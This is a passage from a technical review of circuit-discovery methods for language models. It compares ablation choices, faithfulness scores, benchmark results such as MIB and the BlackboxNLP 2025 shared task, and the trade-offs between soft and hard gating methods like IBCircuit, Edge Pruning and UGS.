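Yu and colleagues, who introduced DiscoGP, argue that only zero ablation is strict enough. They measured the cosine similarity between the activations on GPT-2 small's edges before and after replacement, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. On IOI it was 0.996 for activations from an altered prompt, 0.943 for mean activations and 0.597 for activations from an unrelated sentence. They infer that patched edges still carry much of the information about the task. But two IOI prompts share nearly all their words, and the part of a vector that identifies the correct name can be small and still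 determine the answer. The activations would therefore be similar even if the replacement had removed all information about which name is correct.

### Comparing with a known circuit

Even when the circuit is known and a researcher can check the list of components, the right list can also depend on the ablation, as Miller and colleagues show. In the Tracr model that calculates the share of x's, an edge from the input to an attention head supplies the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the signal on this edge with an activation from another prompt preserves the position, so the model works as before and the edge does not count as part of the circuit. Replacing the signal with zero removes the position and makes the model fail, so the edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation.

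Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and a gradient score for heads using replacements from other prompts, but graded them against the correct circuits for zero ablation. All three methods lost points for leaving out such edges. Miller and colleagues graded them against the correct circuits for replacements from other prompts, and adapted the two node-based methods to edges. All three then recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. This removes an apparent failure, but the two tiny programs are too easy to show a difference between a greedy search and a learned mask.

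*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to contain specified circuits. The benchmark keeps or removes whole nodes, and a node that is kept sends its output everywhere. Copying only the listed edges can therefore break the computation. For one task, the benchmark lists 30 edges, but Geng and colleagues needed 587 to reproduce what the nodes do. Anyone who grades an edge-based method on such a model has to decide which set of edges to treat as the known circuit.

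Circuits identified in trained models are usually compared with a circuit that people found by hand, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. Seth and colleagues tested contextual decomposition, which tracks how much relevant signal each component contributes to the output. Its IOI circuit scored 0.89 with counterfactual activations and 1.00 with zeros. Yet none of its 15 highest-ranked components were among the 15 heads in the hand-found taxonomy, and 12 were MLPs, which the taxonomy leaves out. This lack of overlap doesn't necessarily conflict with the high scores, because the scored circuit appears to be larger than 15 components and may include some of the hand-found heads at lower ranks.

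The hand-found circuit for completing Python documentation is a clearer example of an unreliable reference. When Geng and colleagues replaced the activations outside it with those from other prompts, it gave the full model's answer only 34% of the time. Circuits of the same size from ACDC and from a learned edge mask did slightly better, at 36% and 37%, so low overlap with the hand-found circuit would not be a reason to reject them.

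### What the model can do without the circuit

A sufficient circuit may still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues' original test of completeness removes the same subset of components from the circuit and from the full model, and the two results should stay close for every subset. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers test a random sample.

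Yu and colleagues use a simpler version, in which they remove the whole circuit and measure how often the remaining model is right. They say that the model still performs adequately without a circuit found by patching, so the search must have missed something essential. Their accuracy figures for two tasks are below. In the agreement task, the model must choose the form that fits the subject, such as "themselves" rather than "herself".

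| Method | Agreement, circuit | Agreement, remainder | IOI, circuit | IOI, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 85.2% | 54.6% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 95.5% | 21.0% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 98.0% | 26.0% | 100% | 49.2% |

The IOI results don't support the claim. There are two names to choose from, so guessing gives 50%, and the remainder of the model, once ACDC's circuit is removed, does no better. The agreement results may not support it either. The remainder is right about twice as often for ACDC as for DiscoGP, but if the choice there is also between two forms, as the examples suggest, 54.6% is barely better than guessing, and 21% means that the remainder usually picks the wrong form. DiscoGP also has an advantage on this test because its training loss pushes the remainder towards chance, while ACDC never evaluates the remainder. The stronger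 evidence against ACDC in this table is that its IOI circuit fails when run alone under zero ablation, though ACDC found that circuit using counterfactual activations.

Wu and Barez ran a similar test with a different outcome. When they removed the circuit for a prompt, the rest of the model had low faithfulness, whichever discovery method they had used. On the multiple-choice questions it scored about 0.1 to 0.2, the same as for random circuits. They take this as evidence that their circuits are necessary, but the methods differed greatly in sufficiency. On average, EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to reach a score of 0.6, while Wu and Barez's own method needed only 5,000. Their method builds one circuit from the prompt and one from each of nine paraphrases, then keeps the best. The rest of the model scored about equally badly for both methods, so a low score there doesn't distinguish a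 good circuit from a poor one.

Wu and Barez interpret low scores for both halves as showing only that neither half can work alone. That seems right, and it limits what the test can establish. A low score would be more informative if removing the same number of random edges did much less damage.

A deeper problem is that when two components can replace each other, no circuit can pass all three tests of sufficiency, completeness and minimality. Suppose either of two heads can produce the right output, as in Conmy and colleagues' toy transformer. A circuit with only one of the heads is sufficient and minimal, but it is not complete because the model still works after the circuit is removed. A circuit with both heads is sufficient and complete, but it fails a minimality test that removes one head at a time.

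When two heads are redundant, methods with count penalties tend to keep only one of them, so they score better on minimality tests. Methods with information penalties score better on completeness tests if the cutoff keeps both heads. A comparison that uses only one of these tests may therefore give the better score to whichever method has the penalty that suits that test.

### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

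Even as a measure of sufficiency alone, a faithfulness score can rank two circuits in the wrong order. Geng and colleagues studied this with pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of more components. They scored every circuit in two ways:

1. Faithfulness is the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit on 100 validation prompts, with activations from other prompts, means or zeros outside the circuit. A lower divergence is better.
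2. Held-out behaviour is how often the circuit gives the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, always with activations from other prompts outside the circuit. For Greater-Than, any valid year counts as right.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with worse held-out behaviour has better faithfulness. Choosing at random would misrank about half of the pairs that aren't tied.

One experiment tested the score without using any discovery method. It started from known circuits and replaced anywhere from one to 75% of a circuit's components with components from outside the circuit. It covered ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in ordinary trained models: IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation, and acronyms (producing the initials of a phrase). The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the altered circuits.

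| Task | Other prompts | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Under zero ablation, ranking Greater-Than circuits by faithfulness score was no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score was worse on held-out prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

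Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from real searches. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP (a version of Subnetwork Probing that learns a mask over edges) with 30 random seeds on each task. Each comparison pairs two circuits that the same method found for the same task. The table covers the four tasks in ordinary trained models.

| Method | Misranked, other prompts | Average loss when misranked | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero |
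|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Switching scores did not help much. The overall rate for these tasks under replacement from other prompts was 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with the logit difference and 17.6% with the probability difference.

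The problem arises after the search, when the circuit is already a plain list of components, so it should affect soft and hard methods alike, even though none of the four methods uses soft selection in IBCircuit's sense. If a researcher trains Edge Pruning with a dozen seeds, or IBCircuit with several penalty coefficients, and keeps the circuit with the best validation score, they may discard a better one. The same kind of score also guides the gates during training.

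How much this matters depends on the replacement value. With activations from other prompts, most of the losses are small. Geng and colleagues evaluated 100 held-out prompts with three replacements each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one answer changes the score by a third of a percentage point. In the experiment with altered circuits, a quarter of the misranked pairs in the four ordinary tasks differed by no more than that. The median difference was one point, and 333 of 2,879 pairs differed by five points or more. Many of these pairs are close to ties, and another set of prompts might well have reversed them. Under zero ablation, 10,607 of 16,234 pairs differed by at least five points, which is too much to be explained by chance.

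The two measures can also rank circuits differently, even when both are computed correctly. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% has a different top answer but a KL divergence of 0.0008, while one that gives them 99% and 1% has the same top answer but a divergence of 1.57. Held-out agreement favours the second circuit, though the first circuit's probabilities are much closer to the full model's.

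The held-out behaviour test itself relies on an ablation, since it always replaces activations with ones from other prompts. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and replacement from other prompts rank circuits differently, but not which method is right. Yu and colleagues, who consider zero ablation the only strict test, would blame the held-out test. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures agreement in behaviour and that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the real mechanism.

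They attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model, and replacing those signals changes the conditions under which the components work. One circuit may rank higher only because the replacements disrupt it less. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both validation and held-out prompts. Of these, 53 consisted of two discovered circuits, and 47 of a discovered circuit and the known one. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals on randomly selected edges outside the circuits, trying up to 50 selections. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough, which typically meant the edges into a single unit.

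This supports their explanation, though less strongly than a score of 96 out of 100 suggests. Each pair had many chances to succeed, and some restorations covered 80% of the groups, leaving much less of the ablation in place. Geng and colleagues also point out that the restored signals can supply information that the circuit doesn't compute. The score would be more convincing if it were reported with the share of correct rankings that the same procedure could overturn.

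### Other prompts and other samples

A circuit can also pass every test on its own prompts and fail on slightly different ones. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, keeping 5% of the edges, and tested it on related variants in three models. Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

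Most of these pairs (101 of 136) come from entity binding, a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and asks what one box contains. Results vary across the other tasks. All nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, compared with only 3 of 21 for IOI. A pair counts as a failure if the loss exceeds the noise in the test set, so some failures may be small, but others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

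Rai and colleagues also mixed the prompts of two unrelated tasks and searched for a single circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The circuit found from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. It shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a circuit is one mechanism, since a circuit that contains two can score just as well.

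Learned masks share a weakness with attribution and patching methods. Edge Pruning and IBCircuit both give each component one gate for all the prompts, so a head that matters for a tenth of the prompts competes with heads that matter for every prompt. Rai and colleagues suggest first sorting the prompts into groups with similar attribution scores, then finding a circuit for each group. This sorting can be done before either a soft or a hard search.

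A weaker requirement is stability across samples, meaning that the method finds much the same circuit from another random set of prompts for the same task. Seth and colleagues measured this for EAP-IG on IOI and Greater-Than in six models. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, averaged between 0.80 and 0.92. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, so these values need to be compared with the similarity of random circuits of the same size. Seth and colleagues used a sparsity setting of 0.3. If this removes 30% of the components, as it does in their toolkit's pruning function, two random circuits would have a similarity of about 0.54. A stable method can also be wrong, because it can make the same mistake on every sample.

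If a circuit gives the full model's answer on all 100 randomly chosen prompts, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than 3% of prompts from the same source. But it may still fail on every prompt of a kind that the source never produces. Geng and colleagues mention two lines of earlier work that go beyond average scores. One uses statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localized in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. The other searches for inputs on which published circuits disagree with the full model, which can reveal failures that a random sample would miss.

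## Soft and hard selection compared on the same tasks

Most published comparisons are between complete methods, so the gate, the penalty and the replacement value all change at once. The IBCircuit paper (Bian and colleagues) comes closest to a controlled test of soft against hard gates. It changes one part of its soft method at a time on the Greater-Than task, with gates on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

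### Swapping the gate and the penalty

One variant replaced the sigmoid gate with a hard concrete gate, which can be exactly 0 or 1. The other kept the sigmoid gate but replaced the information penalty with the one from Subnetwork Probing, which penalizes the probability that a gate is open. The comparison used probability difference and KL divergence from the full model, across circuits of different sizes.

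The variant with the count penalty swapped in did about as well as IBCircuit in circuits of fewer than 20 heads, but much worse on both measures in larger circuits.

The gate swap is harder to interpret because its description is ambiguous. On a literal reading, hard concrete gates gave a better probability difference at every size except below about 45 heads. But the paper then discounts very small circuits, where every version had a high KL divergence, and concludes that IBCircuit does better when more heads remain. That argument makes sense only if hard gates did better below 45 heads, so hard gates probably did better in small circuits and soft gates in larger ones. If the literal reading is right, hard gates had the better probability difference at most sizes, and the case for soft gates depends on KL divergence alone.

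Bian and colleagues reasonably argue that a circuit with a high KL divergence explains little. But 45 heads are 31% of all the heads in the model, and the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand has only 26. Soft gates probably outperform hard selection only in circuits larger than most researchers would want.

Neither variant is a typical hard method, because each combines a gate with a penalty designed for the other kind of gate:

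| Gate | Information penalty | Count penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (soft) | IBCircuit | level with IBCircuit below 20 heads, worse above |
| Hard concrete (hard) | probably better than IBCircuit below about 45 heads, worse above | not tested with noise |

The mismatch matters because the information penalty contains the term $-\ln(1-\lambda)$, which is infinite when a gate is exactly 1. With its trainable number at 0 and the usual temperature, a hard concrete gate is exactly 1 in about one draw in six. With 144 such gates, nearly every training step would have an infinite loss. A sigmoid gate is never exactly 0, so the count penalty can't lower its probability of being open below 1. Bian and colleagues must have adjusted both combinations, but they don't explain how. They also don't say whether they chose a new trade-off coefficient for each variant, although the two penalties have different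 scales.

The fairest comparison for IBCircuit would be the untested combination in the table, which uses hard gates, a count penalty and the same noise. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of using a soft gate from the effect of pairing a gate with a penalty that suits it.

The evidence is also limited to one task in one small model, and the people who ran the comparison had developed the soft method. They present the results as curves, without exact values in the text, and don't mention error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. A modest gap between two curves could therefore be due to chance.

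### IBCircuit against older methods

Bian and colleagues also compared the full method with older ones. For circuits of heads, they compared it with Subnetwork Probing, attribution patching and a version of ACDC that they adapted to score nodes. For circuits of edges, they compared it with ACDC and EAP.

| Test | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the hand-found circuit | IBCircuit clearly best | ACDC better |
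| Small circuits of heads | IBCircuit has the higher logit difference | ACDC better |
| Large circuits of heads | others have a higher logit difference above 90 heads | level with ACDC above 70 heads |
| Circuits of edges | IBCircuit better than ACDC and EAP | IBCircuit better than ACDC and EAP |

IBCircuit's lower logit difference on IOI with more than 90 heads may not be a weakness, because it is still about 4, while Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for the full model. If the prompts are comparable, the higher-scoring methods match the full model less closely, perhaps because they leave out the heads that lower the correct name's logit.

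IBCircuit's loss to ACDC on Greater-Than is more serious because it occurs in small circuits. Bian and colleagues suggest that the task is harder for IBCircuit because it has many right answers. But IBCircuit trains against the full model's whole output distribution, so it doesn't need a single right answer. The edge version also beats ACDC on the same task, keeping a probability difference above 0.5 (the full model's is about 0.82) and a KL divergence below 0.15 even in very sparse circuits. The problem seems to come from using gates on heads, but the experiments don't identify why.

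IBCircuit's best results are on edges, but none of its competitors in that comparison was a learned hard mask. Edge Pruning and UGS had both appeared a year earlier, in 2024, and had already beaten ACDC and EAP. The results are therefore evidence that training all the gates together works better than testing edges in order or scoring them from a single gradient, but not that soft gates work better than hard ones.

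The largest published IBCircuit run is on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 2,235,025 edges in the graph that Bian and colleagues use. They compared circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges on IOI, or 1.3% to 3.1% of the total. (Their text gives 97% to 98.5%, which is the share of edges removed.) They report in the same sentence that IBCircuit had a better logit difference than EAP and that it was "comparable to EAP". The second "EAP" is presumably EAP-IG, the other method in the experiment. At this scale, then, thousands of epochs of training did about as well as an attribution method that takes a few gradient passes.

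### Hard masks against greedy search and attribution

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates. All three methods kept about 3.4% of the edges in GPT-2 small, and each run used one H100 GPU. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model and the running time for three training set sizes.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Seconds | KL, 400 examples | Seconds | KL, 100,000 examples | Seconds |
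|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | 0.88 | 40,759 | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.66 | 43 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.22 | 2,931 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

At this sparsity, only Edge Pruning's circuit does better than picking one of the two names at random, which would give a KL divergence of 0.69. ACDC took more than five hours to find a circuit that does no better than guessing. EAP took 21 seconds, but more data didn't improve its results. EAP's running time grows with the number of examples, whereas Edge Pruning takes a fixed number of training steps, so with 100,000 examples Edge Pruning was four times as fast as EAP.

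The gap depends on the task. Edge Pruning matched the other methods at low sparsity and did slightly better at high sparsity on two simple tasks, IOI with a single template and choosing "he" or "she". Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time is good enough for such tasks. Their comparison leaves out EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues developed at about the same time and which usually finds better circuits than EAP.

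The comparison also depends on how circuit size is measured. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* measures sparsity in edges, but a circuit with few edges can still include many heads and MLPs. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains masks on nodes, from whole blocks down to single neurons, and reports that Edge Pruning's node gates do not produce compact circuits.

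Li and Janson reached a similar conclusion about ACDC when they compared it with UGS. The UGS circuit for IOI had 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220 under counterfactual ablation. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence had about twice as many edges, and the best ACDC circuit of comparable size had about twice the divergence. UGS also beat EAP and hard concrete gates at every circuit size on IOI and Greater-Than, with each of the four replacement values they used.

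In this experiment, another kind of hard gate found clearly better circuits than hard concrete gates did on the same edges with the same replacement values. This matters for the choice between soft and hard selection because Bian and colleagues used hard concrete gates in their IBCircuit swap. Even if soft gates had clearly won that comparison, they would only have beaten hard concrete gates, and a better hard gate might have closed the gap.

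### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Results like these are hard to combine because each group uses its own prompts, counterfactuals and circuit sizes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) standardises all three. It has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions, which are split into an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB tests each model only on tasks it can do reasonably well.

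A method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 50%. Let $f(\mathcal{C}_k)$ be the normalized faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. The benchmark computes two scores:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \big|1-f(\mathcal{C}_k)\big|\,dk.$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is lower when circuits behave like the full model, and 0 is perfect. CMD is more relevant for explaining a model.

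UGS, the only learned mask among the original entries, ran on only two of the four models because it needs too much memory for the others. The table below covers the tasks it completed. The first column of results comes from an extra model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit. This column gives the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other columns give CMD.

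| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Exact ablation of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
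| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

UGS, the learned mask, and both versions of EAP-IG perform almost equally well on IOI, but UGS does clearly worse on multiple choice. This is possibly because multiple choice has only 110 training prompts, compared with 10,000 for IOI, and a mask with a gate on every edge may overfit such a small set. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average, but that UGS and the other edge attribution methods are still competitive.

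Exact ablation does badly outside GPT-2, even though it measures each edge's true effect. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and they add that the effects of removing single edges may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. But UGS accounts for such interactions and still isn't the best method, so interactions can't be the whole explanation.

The benchmark builds circuits of every size by ranking edges, which may put a hard method at a disadvantage. Training in UGS pushes each edge's probability towards 0 or 1 to separate the circuit from the rest. It isn't designed to rank the rejected edges, which the benchmark needs in order to build larger circuits.

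### Why small circuits barely count

MIB's near-tie between learned masks and attribution seems to contradict earlier results, in which learned masks did far better. Much of the difference may come from how CMD weights circuit sizes. CMD integrates over the share of edges on a linear scale, so sizes above 10% make up about 90% of the range, and sizes below 1% make up less than 1%.

Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at 1% of the edges or fewer and match the model perfectly from 2% up. With the benchmark's ten sizes, its CMD would be 0.014, among the best scores on IOI. The same calculation gives 0.75 for a method that fails completely at every size up to half of the edges, which matches the score of random circuits on GPT-2.

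The 385-edge circuit that Li and Janson found has 1.2% of the edges in GPT-2 small, and the circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B have less than 0.04% of that model's edges. CMD is barely affected by whether a method can find circuits that small, so two methods can tie on CMD and still differ greatly at high sparsity.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows how large such a gap can be. It compares ACDC and EAP-IG in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with EAP-IG's circuits matched in size to ACDC's. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept only 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed many more edges to match ACDC's accuracy. Neither method uses trained gates, but the comparison means that a good CMD for EAP-IG doesn't guarantee good small circuits.

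Known circuits give yet another ranking. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) scores several methods on 16 cases where the true circuit is known, using the same kind of ranking probability as in MIB's first column:

| Method | Median score |
|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 |
| EAP | 0.960 |
| Subnetwork Probing, gates on edges | 0.855 |
| Subnetwork Probing, gates on nodes | 0.848 |

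The learned masks rank last here. Part of the reason may be that the score depends on the order of all the edges, and a mask that has closed most of its gates gives little information about that order. A mask that picks one of two interchangeable edges also loses points if the known circuit contains both. Neither problem would matter to someone who only wants a small circuit that reproduces the output. Subnetwork Probing is the oldest of the learned masks, so the result may not hold for Edge Pruning or UGS.

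### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, then ran a competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. It singles out two ideas as effective: combining the scores of several methods, and filtering out edges whose effect is unstable.

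Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined attribution with a hard mask. They started Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores instead of from scratch, as Bhaskar and colleagues had suggested for saving time:

1. Take the absolute value of each edge's EAP-IG score and rank the edges within each layer.
2. Turn the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge, with an average that matches a chosen sparsity such as 90%.
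3. Set each hard concrete gate's trainable number to give that probability.
4. Train with Edge Pruning for 1,000 steps.
5. Use the trained gates as scores again, and give each a plus or minus sign for whether the edge helps or hurts.

The last step turns the hard mask back into a ranking, because the competition requires circuits of nine sizes and all nine can be built from scores. Mondorf and colleagues also averaged the scores of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, and their best entry averaged all four sets of scores.

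Nikankin and colleagues worked on the step after scoring, in another paper titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025). They recomputed EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the training prompts and removed edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and built the circuit with integer programming instead of a greedy search.

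The table gives the results on the private test set for the three combinations of model and task that both teams entered.

| Method | CMD, average | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen IOI | CPR, Qwen multiple choice | CPR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.04 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Average of EAP and both EAP-IG versions | 0.04 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
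| Average of all four | 0.03 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.04 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 1.55 |

These gains are smaller than the official summary suggests. Arad and colleagues label all their scores as private, but their EAP-IG scores come from the public test set, where EAP-IG does slightly worse. Compared with the private EAP-IG scores that Mondorf and colleagues report, no entry has a better average CMD, and the improved edge selection has no advantage on any of these three combinations. The improved edge selection did better elsewhere, for example on IOI with Llama, where its CPR was 2.39 against 2.08 for EAP-IG, although that comparison also seems to mix the two test sets.

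Nearly all of the benefit from training a hard mask comes from GPT-2 on IOI, where CPR rises from 1.89 to 2.37. On Qwen, CPR changes by 0.02 or less. CPR is also the less useful score here, because 2.37 means the circuits favour the right name far more strongly than the full model does. The extra training made no measurable difference to how closely the circuits match the full model.

### What 2026 has added

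Two papers from early 2026 test new methods on MIB, but both compare them with attribution rather than with trained gates, so neither gives direct evidence on soft versus hard selection. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* adds RelP, which changes how gradients pass through the model, to EAP and EAP-IG. *Circuit Fingerprints* reports CMD and CPR scores about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks and four model families.

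At least one outside group has implemented IBCircuit. Seth and colleagues include it in CircuitKIT, their toolkit from July 2026, as one of six "stable" methods out of thirteen. "Stable" means that they have tried the method on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, not that it found better circuits. They recommend EAP-IG as the default method. Their version of IBCircuit puts gates on single neurons by default, so it differs slightly from the method that Bian and colleagues evaluated.

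None of the other twelve methods in the toolkit learns a hard mask, so anyone comparing IBCircuit with Edge Pruning or UGS would first have to add that method. No independent group appears to have published that comparison. A fair test would require training both kinds of gate on the same edges with the same replacement value, tuning each penalty separately, and measuring KL divergence over several random seeds. It should use circuits with fewer than 2% of the edges, where the methods are most likely to differ.

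### Cost, memory and data

The choice between these methods often depends on how much compute they need. The run times below are for GPT-2 small on IOI with 200 examples. They come from Bhaskar and colleagues, except the time for EAP-IG, which is EAP's time multiplied by five, the usual number of steps. The last column gives the largest model used with each method in the experiments described here.

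| Method | Time or training length | Memory | Counterfactual prompts for the search | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 seconds | time is the main limit | usually | 1.4 billion |
| EAP | 21 seconds | fits an 8-billion model in MIB | usually | 8 billion |
| EAP-IG | about 105 seconds | fits an 8-billion model in MIB | yes | 8 billion |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 seconds | high; 32 H100 GPUs for the largest model | yes, as published | 13 billion |
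| UGS | 10,000 batches | high; too much for a 2-billion model in MIB | no; can use means or learned constants | 0.5 billion |
| IBCircuit | 1,300 epochs for heads, 3,000 for edges | not reported | no, but the published tests use them | 1.5 billion |

The largest model a method has been run on depends on the hardware as well as the method. Edge Pruning has been run on the largest model because Bhaskar and colleagues spread the work over 32 GPUs, and with similar resources UGS might also handle larger models than it did in MIB. ACDC's limit is harder to avoid because each test depends on the result of the previous one. *Circuit Condensation* reports that ACDC took 3.4 to 5.9 hours per run on the two smallest graphs in its experiments and doesn't use it on the larger ones.

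Edge Pruning also needs a modified version of each architecture. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* leaves it out of the Python documentation task because the official code doesn't support that task's attention-only model.

Seth and colleagues use IBCircuit in CircuitKIT, alongside contextual decomposition, when a user has ordinary prompts but no counterfactuals. A hard mask trained with means or learned constants could also be used in this case, so this is not a reason to prefer soft gates.
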